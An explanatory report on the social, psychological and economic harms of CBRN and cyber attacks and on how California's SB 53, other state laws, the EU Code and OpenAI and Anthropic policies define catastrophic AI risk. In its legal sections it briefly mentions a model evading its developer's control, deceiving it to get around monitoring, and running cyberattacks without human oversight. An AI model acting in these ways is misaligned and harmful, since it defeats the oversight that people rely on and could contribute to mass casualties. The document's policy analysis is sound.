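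Precautions can also kill. None of the missiles fired at Israel in 1991 carried a chemical warhead, but the alerts led to deaths from heart and breathing complications. The first alert, which lasted 140 minutes, was especially dangerous. *Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War* also lists carbon monoxide poisoning from heaters in sealed rooms, falls, and a rise in fatal car crashes. *Atropine poisoning in children during the Persian Gulf crisis* reports that over four months, hospitals treated 268 children who had misused automatic injectors of a nerve-agent antidote.

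During the hurried evacuation around Fukushima, about 50 frail patients died, whereas the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Comparing these numbers is somewhat unfair to the decision to evacuate, because staying would have exposed some people to more radiation, and officials had to decide before they knew how bad the accident would become. A slower evacuation with proper medical care might have avoided most of the harm from both the move and the radiation.

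### Trust in the authorities

An attack can damage trust when officials are slow or wrong, and people who distrust officials may ignore advice that would protect them. The best figures come from the anthrax letters. Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues found in *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (2002) that only 44% of people across six sites kept to their 60 days of antibiotics. The share ranged from 21% at a New York postal facility to 64% at Brentwood, the Washington facility where two workers had died. Jefferds and colleagues found a lower figure, 40%, among 245 of the Washington workers, but they surveyed whichever workers were easy to reach, which may explain part of the gap.

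For *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002) questioned 100 randomly chosen postal workers. Of the 100, 94 collected the preventive drugs, 68 started taking them, and 21 of those 68 soon stopped. They cited side effects, but also said they did not believe they had been exposed to anthrax. Their doubts are understandable, because the first tests of their building were negative and later ones were positive.

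Workers at the Brentwood postal facility had more reason to be angry. US Senate staff began taking antibiotics soon after an anthrax letter was opened in their workplace on 15 October, but Brentwood, which had handled the letter, stayed open until 21 October. Brentwood workers still had the highest adherence to antibiotics of the six sites, apparently because the deaths of two colleagues persuaded them to take the pills whatever they thought of the government. However, Jefferds and colleagues found that anxious workers were more likely to stop taking them.

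*The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* attributes the psychological harm after the 1986 nuclear accident partly to forced evacuation and mistrust of official reassurance. It suggests that some deaths from suicide and drinking count as indirect consequences. Governments meant well when they classed people in affected areas as "sufferers", but the label may also have done harm. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* cites an earlier finding that it encouraged people to see themselves as helpless invalids. An attack can also increase trust in government. Polls recorded a sharp rise in Americans' trust in the federal government in the weeks after 9/11.

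### Why do these weapons frighten people so much?

The standard account of how people perceive risk comes from a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable and how new each one was. The ratings fell along two main dimensions. The first, "dread risk", covers hazards that people feel they cannot control or avoid, that can kill many at once, and that strike unfairly. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that people cannot see, that are new, or whose effects come late. People's demand for strict regulation followed dread much more closely than it followed experts' estimates of yearly deaths. In one comparison of 30 hazards, a group of American women voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it 20th.

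Nerve gas, germs and radiation score high on both dimensions. After a shooting, people nearby know that it is over and who was hit, but a passenger who has left a contaminated train may wonder for years whether they were harmed.

Researchers disagree about whether this extra fear is an error. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 a year for 10 years. Most people find the first much worse, and the paper argues that they may be right, because a sudden loss can do more damage to a population over time. According to *The Risks We Dread*, people may be especially sensitive to events that could kill a group as large as their own circle of family, friends and colleagues. If so, fear should rise steeply up to roughly 100 deaths and more slowly after that, so an attack that killed 10,000 people would not cause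 100 times as much fear as one that killed 100. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* gives the argument that the extra fear is an error because fear of terrorism can draw money away from education and health care.

Fear can also lead people into greater danger. After 9/11 many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of the previous five years and estimated in 2004 that about 350 extra people had died in the last three months of 2001, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and raised the figure to about 1,500. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* cites an estimate of 2,170.

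These estimates depend on a guess about how many people would have died on the roads without 9/11. They also attribute the switch to fear, though longer security queues and a recession kept people off planes too. Su and other psychologists argued in 2009 that the extra deaths were concentrated in the north-east and came from stressed or intoxicated driving more than from extra miles. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with state figures showing that deaths had risen more where people drove more. In Spain, by contrast, road deaths did not rise after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, even though fewer people took trains.

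Fear seems likely to have caused at least some of the American deaths under either explanation, since Su and colleagues also blamed the emotional effects of the attacks. The exact number is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### Is mass panic real?

More than 50 years of research have found that panic is very rare in emergencies and that people are much more likely to help one another, according to *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident*. Researchers define panic more narrowly than everyday speech does, as impulsive, selfish and uncoordinated behaviour, although films and some emergency plans assume that frightened crowds trample each other. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites evidence that about 15% of people freeze.

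The Tokyo sarin attack fits this finding well. Okumura and colleagues list how 498 victims reached St. Luke's Hospital. Only 35 came by ambulance, while 174 walked, 120 took taxis and 67 got lifts from passing strangers. Two of three victims whose hearts had stopped arrived in private cars that had been passing a station. The drivers were unknowingly at risk, since sarin vapour from victims' clothing was making ambulance crews ill.

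Other researchers do describe public panic. *The manifestation and causes of public panic* uses the term for the early weeks of COVID-19 in China, when others feared people from Wuhan. Carvalho and Petterson both use it for Goiânia. Part of this dispute is about what counts as panic. Queuing for hours to be checked with a Geiger counter shows fear, but it is neither impulsive nor selfish. Stoning a stranger's car is harder to excuse. The hostility in Brazil came largely from people far away who were in no danger, whereas the disaster studies mostly concern people caught in the emergency. People at the scene can therefore cooperate even when people elsewhere are cruel.

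The false belief that people will panic can also cause harm. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (2026) explains that officials who expect a stampede may hold back a clear warning, which puts people in more danger. People may also refuse to undress and wash after a chemical release if they don't know why they must.

Clear information seems to reduce unnecessary hospital visits. *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism* tested reactions to imagined attacks in a randomised trial with about 1,800 participants. About 45% said they would be likely or very likely to go to a hospital. Those who had read official advice were less likely to say so, even when they had also read rumours meant to make them go. The trial measured intentions, and people may act differently in a real attack.

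### Turning fear into numbers

The simplest measure is the ratio of people who seek care to people the weapon injured. It helps hospitals plan, but it depends heavily on who counts as injured. In Goiânia the authorities checked about 450 people for each contaminated person, 5,600 for each of the 20 whom doctors first sent to hospital, and 28,000 for each death. The ratio also ignores how severe or lasting the harm is, so a person who queued for an hour counts the same as one who had nightmares for ten years.

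Economic loss covers things that health measures leave out, such as closed streets and unsold crops. Petterson put the loss of taxed sales in Goiás in October and November 1987 at about $20 million, and he thought the loss of untaxed sales was several times as large. But buyers who avoided Goiás presumably bought some of the same goods from other states, so Brazil as a whole lost less than Goiás did. The loss also depends on decisions that officials make under pressure. The IAEA judged that the first limits for evacuating and closing off areas in Goiânia were about a tenth of the lowest internationally recommended levels, and blamed political and social pressure. The strict limits led to more than 275 lorry loads of radioactive waste, and the cost of that waste could be attributed to the caesium, to public fear or to the government.

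Economists can also ask people what they would pay to prevent different kinds of death. In a 2009 American survey, Kip Viscusi found that people valued preventing a terrorism death about as much as preventing a traffic death, and nearly twice as much as preventing a death from a natural disaster. Dread may therefore add less to the value people place on a life than Slovic's work suggests.

Health economists combine death and illness in the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

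DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (people ill × severity × years of illness)

A severity weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main international source of these weights, gives a moderate anxiety disorder a weight of about 0.13.

A rough comparison of the Tokyo attack with the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose each person killed lost 40 years of life in Tokyo and 50 at Pulse, where most of the victims were young. Suppose also that each year of lasting stress counts as 0.13 of a lost year of life, that the stress continued for ten years, and that 100 Pulse survivors had it. For Tokyo, the low estimate counts only the roughly 260 people with symptoms in the study by Sugiyama and colleagues, and the high estimate applies the study's 35.1% rate to all 6,213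 survivors.

| | Tokyo, low estimate | Tokyo, high estimate | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 14 | 14 | 49 |
| Years lost to early death | 560 | 560 | 2,450 |
| People with lasting stress | 262 | 2,181 | 100 |
| Years lost to stress | 341 | 2,835 | 130 |
| Total DALYs | about 900 | about 3,400 | about 2,600 |

The Pulse attack killed three and a half times as many people as the Tokyo attack. Measured in DALYs, Tokyo was about 30% worse than Pulse under the high estimate, but Pulse was still much worse under the low estimate. The two attacks would be equal if about a quarter of Tokyo's survivors had stress lasting ten years, or if nearly half had stress lasting five. The calculation omits gunshot wounds, eye damage and families' grief, any of which could change the result. The largest uncertainty, however, is the health of the 5,466 Tokyo survivors outside the study.

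## How many deaths or dollars make an attack catastrophic?

California's law on advanced AI treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's main safety policy sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, and Anthropic's compares the novel weapons that most concern the company with COVID-19, which killed millions. The choice of threshold matters because several past attacks with chemical weapons, biological weapons or malicious code come close to California's figures, but none comes near the companies' figures.

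### The figures in laws and company policies

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

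New York and Illinois have since adopted California's figures in their own definitions of catastrophic risk, which appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in SB 315, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's applies.

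The European Union has no comparable number. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers "systemic risk". The Act describes this as a risk of large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety or society as a whole. The duty to report incidents starts much lower. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), begins at one death or serious harm to one person's health.

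OpenAI has two definitions. One is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The other is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how it meets its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure.

| Text | Status or date | People | Money | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
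| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, voluntary | No figure for systemic risk; incident reports start at one death or one person seriously harmed | No figure | No |
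| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 | July 2026 | No figure; for novel weapons, consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | No figure | Not specified |

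The number 50 seems to be a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis lists it as 50. New York also began with 100, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed among the main differences from California. New York legislators then replaced their own term, "critical harm", with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill, also proposed 100. SB 53 opens with 16 findings about the benefits and dangers of AI, but none explains the choice of 50.

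### What else SB 53 requires

The amount of harm is only part of California's test. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
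- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition also includes, in effect, a rough test for uplift. The developer's work on the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the law excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

SB 53 mainly concerns risks that a developer can foresee, but it also covers harm that has already happened. If a catastrophic risk results in harm, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are still in danger.

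### Past attacks under the SB 53 test

None of the seven attacks compared earlier involved a frontier model, so none meets the definition. The table below covers hypothetical versions in which the attackers did the same harm with expert-level help from a frontier model.

| Attack | More than 50 dead or seriously injured? | More than $1 billion in property damage? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
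| Tokyo sarin attack | Probably, by a narrow margin | No agreed total | Probably |
| US anthrax letters | No | Possibly | Unclear |
| Chlorine bombs in Iraq | Unclear for any one attack | No agreed total | Unclear |
| Islamic State's mustard agent | Unclear for any one attack | No agreed total | Unclear |
| NotPetya | No | Probably | Only if AI ran the attack without real human oversight |
| Pulse nightclub shooting | Probably | No agreed total | No |
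| 9/11 | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether the Tokyo attack qualifies depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which SB 53 does not define. Doctors rated 54 patients severe or critical, four more than the limit. If a court counted only the 17 critical patients and added all 14 deaths, the total would be at most 31 and the attack would not qualify. Including the 984 people with moderate poisoning would put the total far above the limit. California's criminal law treats a loss of consciousness or a broken bone as serious bodily injury, and a court might borrow that standard, but SB 53 does not require it to.

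Counting mental illness as serious injury could also decide whether the Tokyo attack passes the threshold. At least 260 survivors had lasting symptoms of stress, so they alone would take the total far above 50. SB 53 uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, but its definition of catastrophic risk has only "serious injury". A lawyer for the survivors could argue that the legislature left out "physical" on purpose, and a lawyer for the developer could reply that the drafting was loose and nobody meant to include trauma. The developer's reading seems more likely to win because "serious injury" comes straight after "death", but no court has ruled on it.

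The anthrax letters killed or sickened 22 people, well below the casualty threshold. They could still meet the dollar threshold, because the FBI put the damage at more than $1 billion. But much of that was the cost of cleaning buildings, and contamination may not count as property damage. In a 2024 insurance case, the California Supreme Court held that the mere presence of the COVID-19 virus in a building generally does not count. Anthrax has a stronger claim to being property damage, because the spores survive for years and the owners had to fumigate. The sender also mailed the letters in two batches about three weeks apart, and if each batch was a separate incident, neither may have cost $1 billion.

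The "single incident" requirement matters even more for the chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria. Each campaign made hundreds of people ill over a year or more, but the law would assess the attacks separately. Among the chlorine bombings, the strongest candidate is the set of three that made about 350 people ill on one day in March 2007. Whether they qualified would depend on whether three bombs in one province on one day counted as one incident, and on how many of the 350 people were seriously injured. Islamic State's attack on Taza was a single event with hundreds of reported injuries, and mustard burns can be serious, so it might meet the threshold if good medical records existed.

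NotPetya shows how a cyberattack can be catastrophic under the law without killing anyone. Meeting either the death threshold or the dollar threshold is enough, and the dollar threshold is a billion. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should cover wiped data and ruined software as well as hardware. Only about a tenth of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in losses would have to count, though a strict court might exclude the part of that estimate that comes from sales companies lost while their computers were down. The outbreak spread from one initial attack, so treating it as a single incident seems reasonable.

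For a cyberattack, the condition on the AI's role is harder to meet. With a chemical or biological weapon, expert-level help from the model to a human attacker is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped someone's control. If Russian officers had used a model to write NotPetya faster and then released it themselves, the attack would fall outside the definition even though it caused the same $10 billion in damage.

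This gap affects most of the AI-assisted hacking known so far. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people still made a few decisions per target, and a court could well call that meaningful oversight. AI ran only about 9% of the cyberattacks listed by *AI Hacking Incidents* on its own, though the share is likely to grow as hackers automate more of their work.

The Pulse shooting and 9/11 would not be catastrophic under SB 53 even if a model had planned every step, because people carried out both attacks and neither used a CBRN weapon. Yet 9/11 easily passes the threshold of 50 deaths and serious injuries, and Pulse passes it if at least two of the wounded were seriously hurt. With the same help from a model, a nerve agent attack that killed three people and seriously injured 48 would be catastrophic.

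California's law also does not add up the harm from many small attacks. Tech Against Terrorism linked more than 50 deaths in total to AI use, but the average was only about two per case. Boko Haram could use AI to make its raids deadlier for years without causing an incident that meets California's definition of catastrophic.

### Fear, evacuation and lost trade

The three state laws leave out most of the harm in mass disruption. Fear does not count unless "serious injury" includes mental illness. Property damage does not include the cost of moving people out of a contaminated district or the income a shop loses when customers stay away. Under SB 53, the losses of farmers in Goiás after the 1987 accident would probably not count, because their crops were undamaged. California and New York also exclude losses in the value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price after an attack does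 not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

California's legislators seem to have narrowed this part during drafting. The earlier draft with the 100-person threshold covered damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase that could more easily have included lost income. The final text covers only damage to, or loss of, property.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is close to the state laws on this point, but its Preparedness Framework measures "economic damage", a much wider category that includes losses from evacuations, closed shops and cancelled flights. The Preparedness Framework still doesn't count fear unless it makes people gravely ill. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 is wider still, because it refers to the pandemic's consequences, which included closed schools, lost jobs and loneliness as well as deaths. The definitions with the highest thresholds therefore count the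 most kinds of harm.

Europe's approach gives disruption more weight. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the Code must report such a disruption within two days. They have ten days to report a death. But the European rules also miss much of what a city loses when frightened people stay home, because shopping streets are not critical infrastructure.

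### How one company can use two definitions

OpenAI's two definitions differ widely. "Thousands" of people means at least 2,000, which is 40 times the 50 in its Frontier Governance Framework. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times the $1 billion in the other definition. Anthropic's gap is larger. Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, roughly 140,000 times the 50 in the California law that Anthropic also has to obey.

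Both companies handle this by keeping their legal compliance documents separate from their own policies. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU Code, so it had to adopt something like the statutory figures. It explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that document reflects OpenAI's own, changing approach to the most serious dangers. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in the policy and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

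A company can consistently use one threshold for the risks it must assess by law and a higher one for the risks it tracks most closely. But the results can be awkward, as with a dirty bomb. If property damage made up enough of the tens of billions of dollars in Levi and Kelly's imagined attack, the attack would be catastrophic under SB 53, and OpenAI would have to consider the risk in its legal assessments. It would still be well below "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework, which puts radiological weapons among the risks that OpenAI is studying rather than those it tracks most closely.

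OpenAI's legal framework also differs slightly from the California law it is meant to satisfy, in that it mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries. The Tokyo attack, which killed 14 people, would fall below OpenAI's figure but probably meet California's. The omission may have little practical effect, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of the risks it covers, and the law applies regardless of the framework's wording.

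The figures may also influence safeguards less than expected. OpenAI's two documents set almost the same capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, although one document's definition of harm starts at 50 deaths and the other's at thousands. Evaluators can test whether a model helps a novice make a known poison, but not whether the novice would then kill 40 people or 4,000, which depends on the place, the weather and luck.

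### Should the bar be low or high?

Legislators in the three states have chosen a low bar, arguing mainly that it provides early warning. AGORA's text of SB 53 includes a finding that prompt reports let the government respond if new models develop dangerous abilities. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, similarly calls for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

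The history of attacks supports the lower threshold. No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, and no cyberattack has cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the law used only OpenAI's higher thresholds, the first attack to cross them would be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion would trigger an official report after an attack like the Tokyo sarin attack or an automated NotPetya, while there was still time to learn from it.

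However, the earliest warnings under SB 53 do not depend on these figures. A developer must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of one, if it leads to even one injury. Even if nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The figure of 50 therefore affects which dangers a developer must plan for more than it affects when the state first learns of a problem.

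The other argument for the low bar is legal clarity. With one definition in all three states, a developer can write one assessment, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. A regulator can also enforce a number more easily than a phrase such as "the most severe potential harms". As the seven attacks show, the clarity is only partial, because a figure of 50 does not help much when nobody has defined a serious injury or a single incident.

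SB 53's supporters included the Service Employees International Union, a large trade union, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Supporters of the law don't necessarily endorse its threshold for catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but still keeps a far higher threshold in its own policy.

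OpenAI says it set a high bar in its policy so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its safety measures also address many smaller harms. Anthropic says it set its own bar high because it wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than on every legal obligation.

Suppose a company can work on only one of two dangers this year. One has a 1% chance of killing 60 people, and the other has a 0.01% chance of killing a million. The first is a hundred times more likely, but its expected number of deaths is 0.6, compared with 100 for the second. A rule that treats both simply as catastrophic gives the company no reason to start with the second.

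A high bar should also cause fewer false alarms. Almost any chemical attack in a crowded station might seriously injure 51 people, so a company that withheld a model over every such scenario would withhold a great many models. It would also have to refuse more legitimate questions from chemists and doctors. The companies have a financial interest in this argument, since a higher bar leaves them freer to release products. Their reasoning therefore needs checking, though it could still be right.

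Much of the disagreement goes away once we compare the consequences of crossing each bar. Under SB 53, a company has to assess the risk, publish a summary and report incidents, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. Under the Preparedness Framework, it has to hold a model back until the safeguards are good enough, or in the most serious cases stop developing it. A false alarm would mean some extra paperwork under SB 53, but under the Framework the company could lose a product. It therefore makes sense to set a low bar for reporting and a higher one for stopping work.

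SB 53's weakness is that it sets no limit on how much risk a company may accept. A developer could conclude that its model might help someone kill 60 people, publish a summary of that finding and release the model anyway, if its own framework allowed this. The public would know about the risk, but the company would base its decision on a higher threshold that it set itself and can change, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

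California's own figures will be harder to change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to several definitions in SB 53, including that of a frontier model, but not that of catastrophic risk. Unless the legislature acts, inflation will lower the dollar threshold in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2036 would be worth about $740 million in today's money.

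## How bad could each kind of attack get, and does AI raise the limit?

A threshold of thousands of deaths matters only for attacks that could kill that many people. The harm ceiling of a kind of attack is the most harm it could realistically cause. Official estimates put deaths in the hundreds for a dirty bomb and in the thousands or low tens of thousands for a chemical attack, while a contagious disease could kill millions. A cyberattack might cost hundreds of billions of dollars but kill comparatively few people. AI can make any of these attacks more common without raising the ceiling. Whether it can also raise the ceiling is mainly a question about biological attacks.

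### Published estimates of deaths and costs

In 2004 and 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security drafted 15 disaster scenarios for emergency planners. It chose them to show a "plausible range of major events", according to the National Academies, so they are not upper limits. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists the projected deaths, injuries and costs.

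In the radiological scenario, terrorists set off dirty bombs in three neighbouring cities. The list gives 20,000 contaminations in each city, a cost in the billions of dollars, and 180 deaths, though it is unclear whether that is the total or the figure for each city, which would make 540 in all. The four chemical scenarios range from 150 deaths to 17,500. An anthrax attack on a city kills or injures 13,000 people, although anthrax does not pass from person to person. Pneumonic plague, which does, kills 2,500 and injures 7,000. A cyberattack on the financial system injures nobody and costs only millions of dollars.

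Real events have since shown that several of these figures were too low. The list includes a natural influenza pandemic that kills 87,000 people, but COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. It puts the cost of a major hurricane in the millions of dollars, but Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion a few months later. NotPetya cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion. Other figures look high compared with real terrorist attacks. In the nerve-agent scenario, sarin kills 6,000 people, more than 400 times as many as in the Tokyo attack. The planners evidently assumed that almost everything would go right for the attackers.

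A 1993 comparison by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment comes closer to a true ceiling. It estimated that a military-scale attack on a large city would kill about 300 to 8,000 people with sarin and about 130,000 to 3 million with anthrax. Brookings (2016) reproduces the office's estimate of 570,000 to 1.9 million deaths from a hydrogen bomb, along with its caution that the sarin and anthrax figures assume highly efficient delivery against unprotected people. The top of the anthrax range therefore describes what a competent air force might do to a city with no warning and no antibiotics, but it still shows that a weapon can cause mass destruction without being contagious.

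British officials rate each danger by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the top rating, catastrophic, to a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in which up to half the population falls ill. Officials put its likelihood at 5 to 25% over five years. A national power outage, a large failure of the water supply and one of the three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks are also rated catastrophic.

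Cyberattacks mostly rank lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes scenarios, including an attack on a water company, that officials rate as moderate, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. So officials must expect hackers to do much less damage than the worst water failure from any cause. Power may be different because a cyberattack could cause the national grid to collapse, as The Record noted of an earlier edition of the register.

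The highest British category covers events of very different severity. In the 2023 edition, "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people would get the same rating as COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

All these estimates are far above what attackers have achieved. The Geneva Association's *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025) summarises a University of Maryland database of attacks by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government. From 1990 to 2023, 273 attacks reached the point of use, killing fewer than two people each on average. Chemical agents killed 438 people, biological agents 15, and radiological material none.

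| Kind of attack | Published estimates | What mainly limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological | 180 deaths, or 540 if the figure is per city; billions of dollars | Amount of material, area, and time to leave |
| Chemical | 150 to 17,500 deaths in US planning scenarios | Amount of chemical and number of people close to it |
| Biological, not contagious | 13,000 dead or injured in a planning scenario; up to 3 million deaths in a military-scale attack | Amount of agent, efficiency of the attack, and speed of treatment |
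| Biological, contagious | 2,500 deaths in the plague scenario; millions in the worst natural pandemics | Immunity, treatment and changes in behaviour |
| Cyber | Up to 200 deaths in British scenarios; $243 billion to $1 trillion for a long blackout | Number of systems with the same flaw, and time to restore them |

### What limits each kind of attack

Radioactive dust and poison gas get weaker as they spread. Covering twice the area with the same amount of material halves the average dose, and at some point the dose no longer kills. An attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people generally needs much more material or a much denser crowd.

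People can usually walk away from a contaminated street before they receive a deadly dose of radiation, so a dirty bomb causes large financial losses but kills few people. A nerve agent can kill within minutes, which leaves less time to escape. The worst chemical disasters have involved industrial quantities of chemicals. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. A more poisonous chemical would do more harm for a given amount, but it would still have to reach each victim.

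The maximum harm from anthrax is higher because a very small amount can infect a person. But each victim must have contact with material from the original release, so the number of infections stops growing once exposure ends. Doctors can also prevent many deaths if they recognise the attack in time, as they tried to do with preventive antibiotics after the 2001 anthrax letters. The maximum harm therefore depends partly on the victims' health service.

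Malicious software can copy itself, so the amount an attacker starts with hardly matters. NotPetya spread worldwide from one initial attack. The number of computers with the same flaw limits how far such software spreads, and how fast people can restore those computers limits the harm. After an accidental grid failure across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, nearly everyone had power again within a day. If an attack physically damaged equipment, repairs would take longer, and people would start to die as hospitals, water pumps and heating failed.

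The best-known estimate for such a blackout comes from a 2015 report by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies and the insurance market Lloyd's. The report modelled a cyberattack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States and put the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. That would exceed even the financial figure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No cyberattack has come close to that cost, so the estimate rests on assumptions about how much equipment hackers could damage at once.

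*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This larger number often appears in the debate, but it is not a ceiling on the damage one attack could do, because it adds together a vast number of incidents, most of them small, and global spending on defence.

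### Why contagion is the main route to mass destruction

A small attack with a contagious disease can cause widespread harm, because each infected person can infect others. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects.

Suppose an attack infects 100 people. If each person infects 0.8 others on average, the next round has 80 cases, the one after that has 64, and the outbreak dies out after a total of about 500 cases. If each person infects 1.5 others, the total reaches about 17,000 after ten rounds and is still growing. The attacker did the same thing both times. With chemicals or radiation, going from 500 victims to 17,000 would take a far larger attack.

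A contagious disease can cause mass destruction only if it keeps spreading despite treatment, isolation and people's own caution. Plague can spread between people, but in the US planning scenarios it kills fewer people than the deadliest chemical attack. Antibiotics work against it if doctors give them early, and health officials can find and isolate patients.

Several natural pandemics have killed millions of people. Influenza killed about 50 million in 1918 and 1919 by a common estimate, and COVID-19 has killed millions more. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated future outbreaks and estimated that respiratory pandemics would kill an average of 2.5 million people a year worldwide. Most years would have far fewer deaths, and rare, severe years would account for much of the average. The simulation covers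 natural outbreaks, so it shows how deadly contagion can be but not how likely an attack is.

Official assessments agree on the ranking. In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency called respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest risk to the country's health security. The research organisation RAND assessed six threats to civilisation for the US government in 2024. The six include severe pandemics, whether natural or from synthetic biology, but not chemical, radiological or cyber attacks, according to the abstract in a library record from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*).

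Contagion also gives most attackers a reason to hold back, because they could not keep a pandemic from reaching their own families, supporters and soldiers. This probably deters most governments and any group that wants to rule a territory, but it would not deter a cult that hopes for the end of the world.

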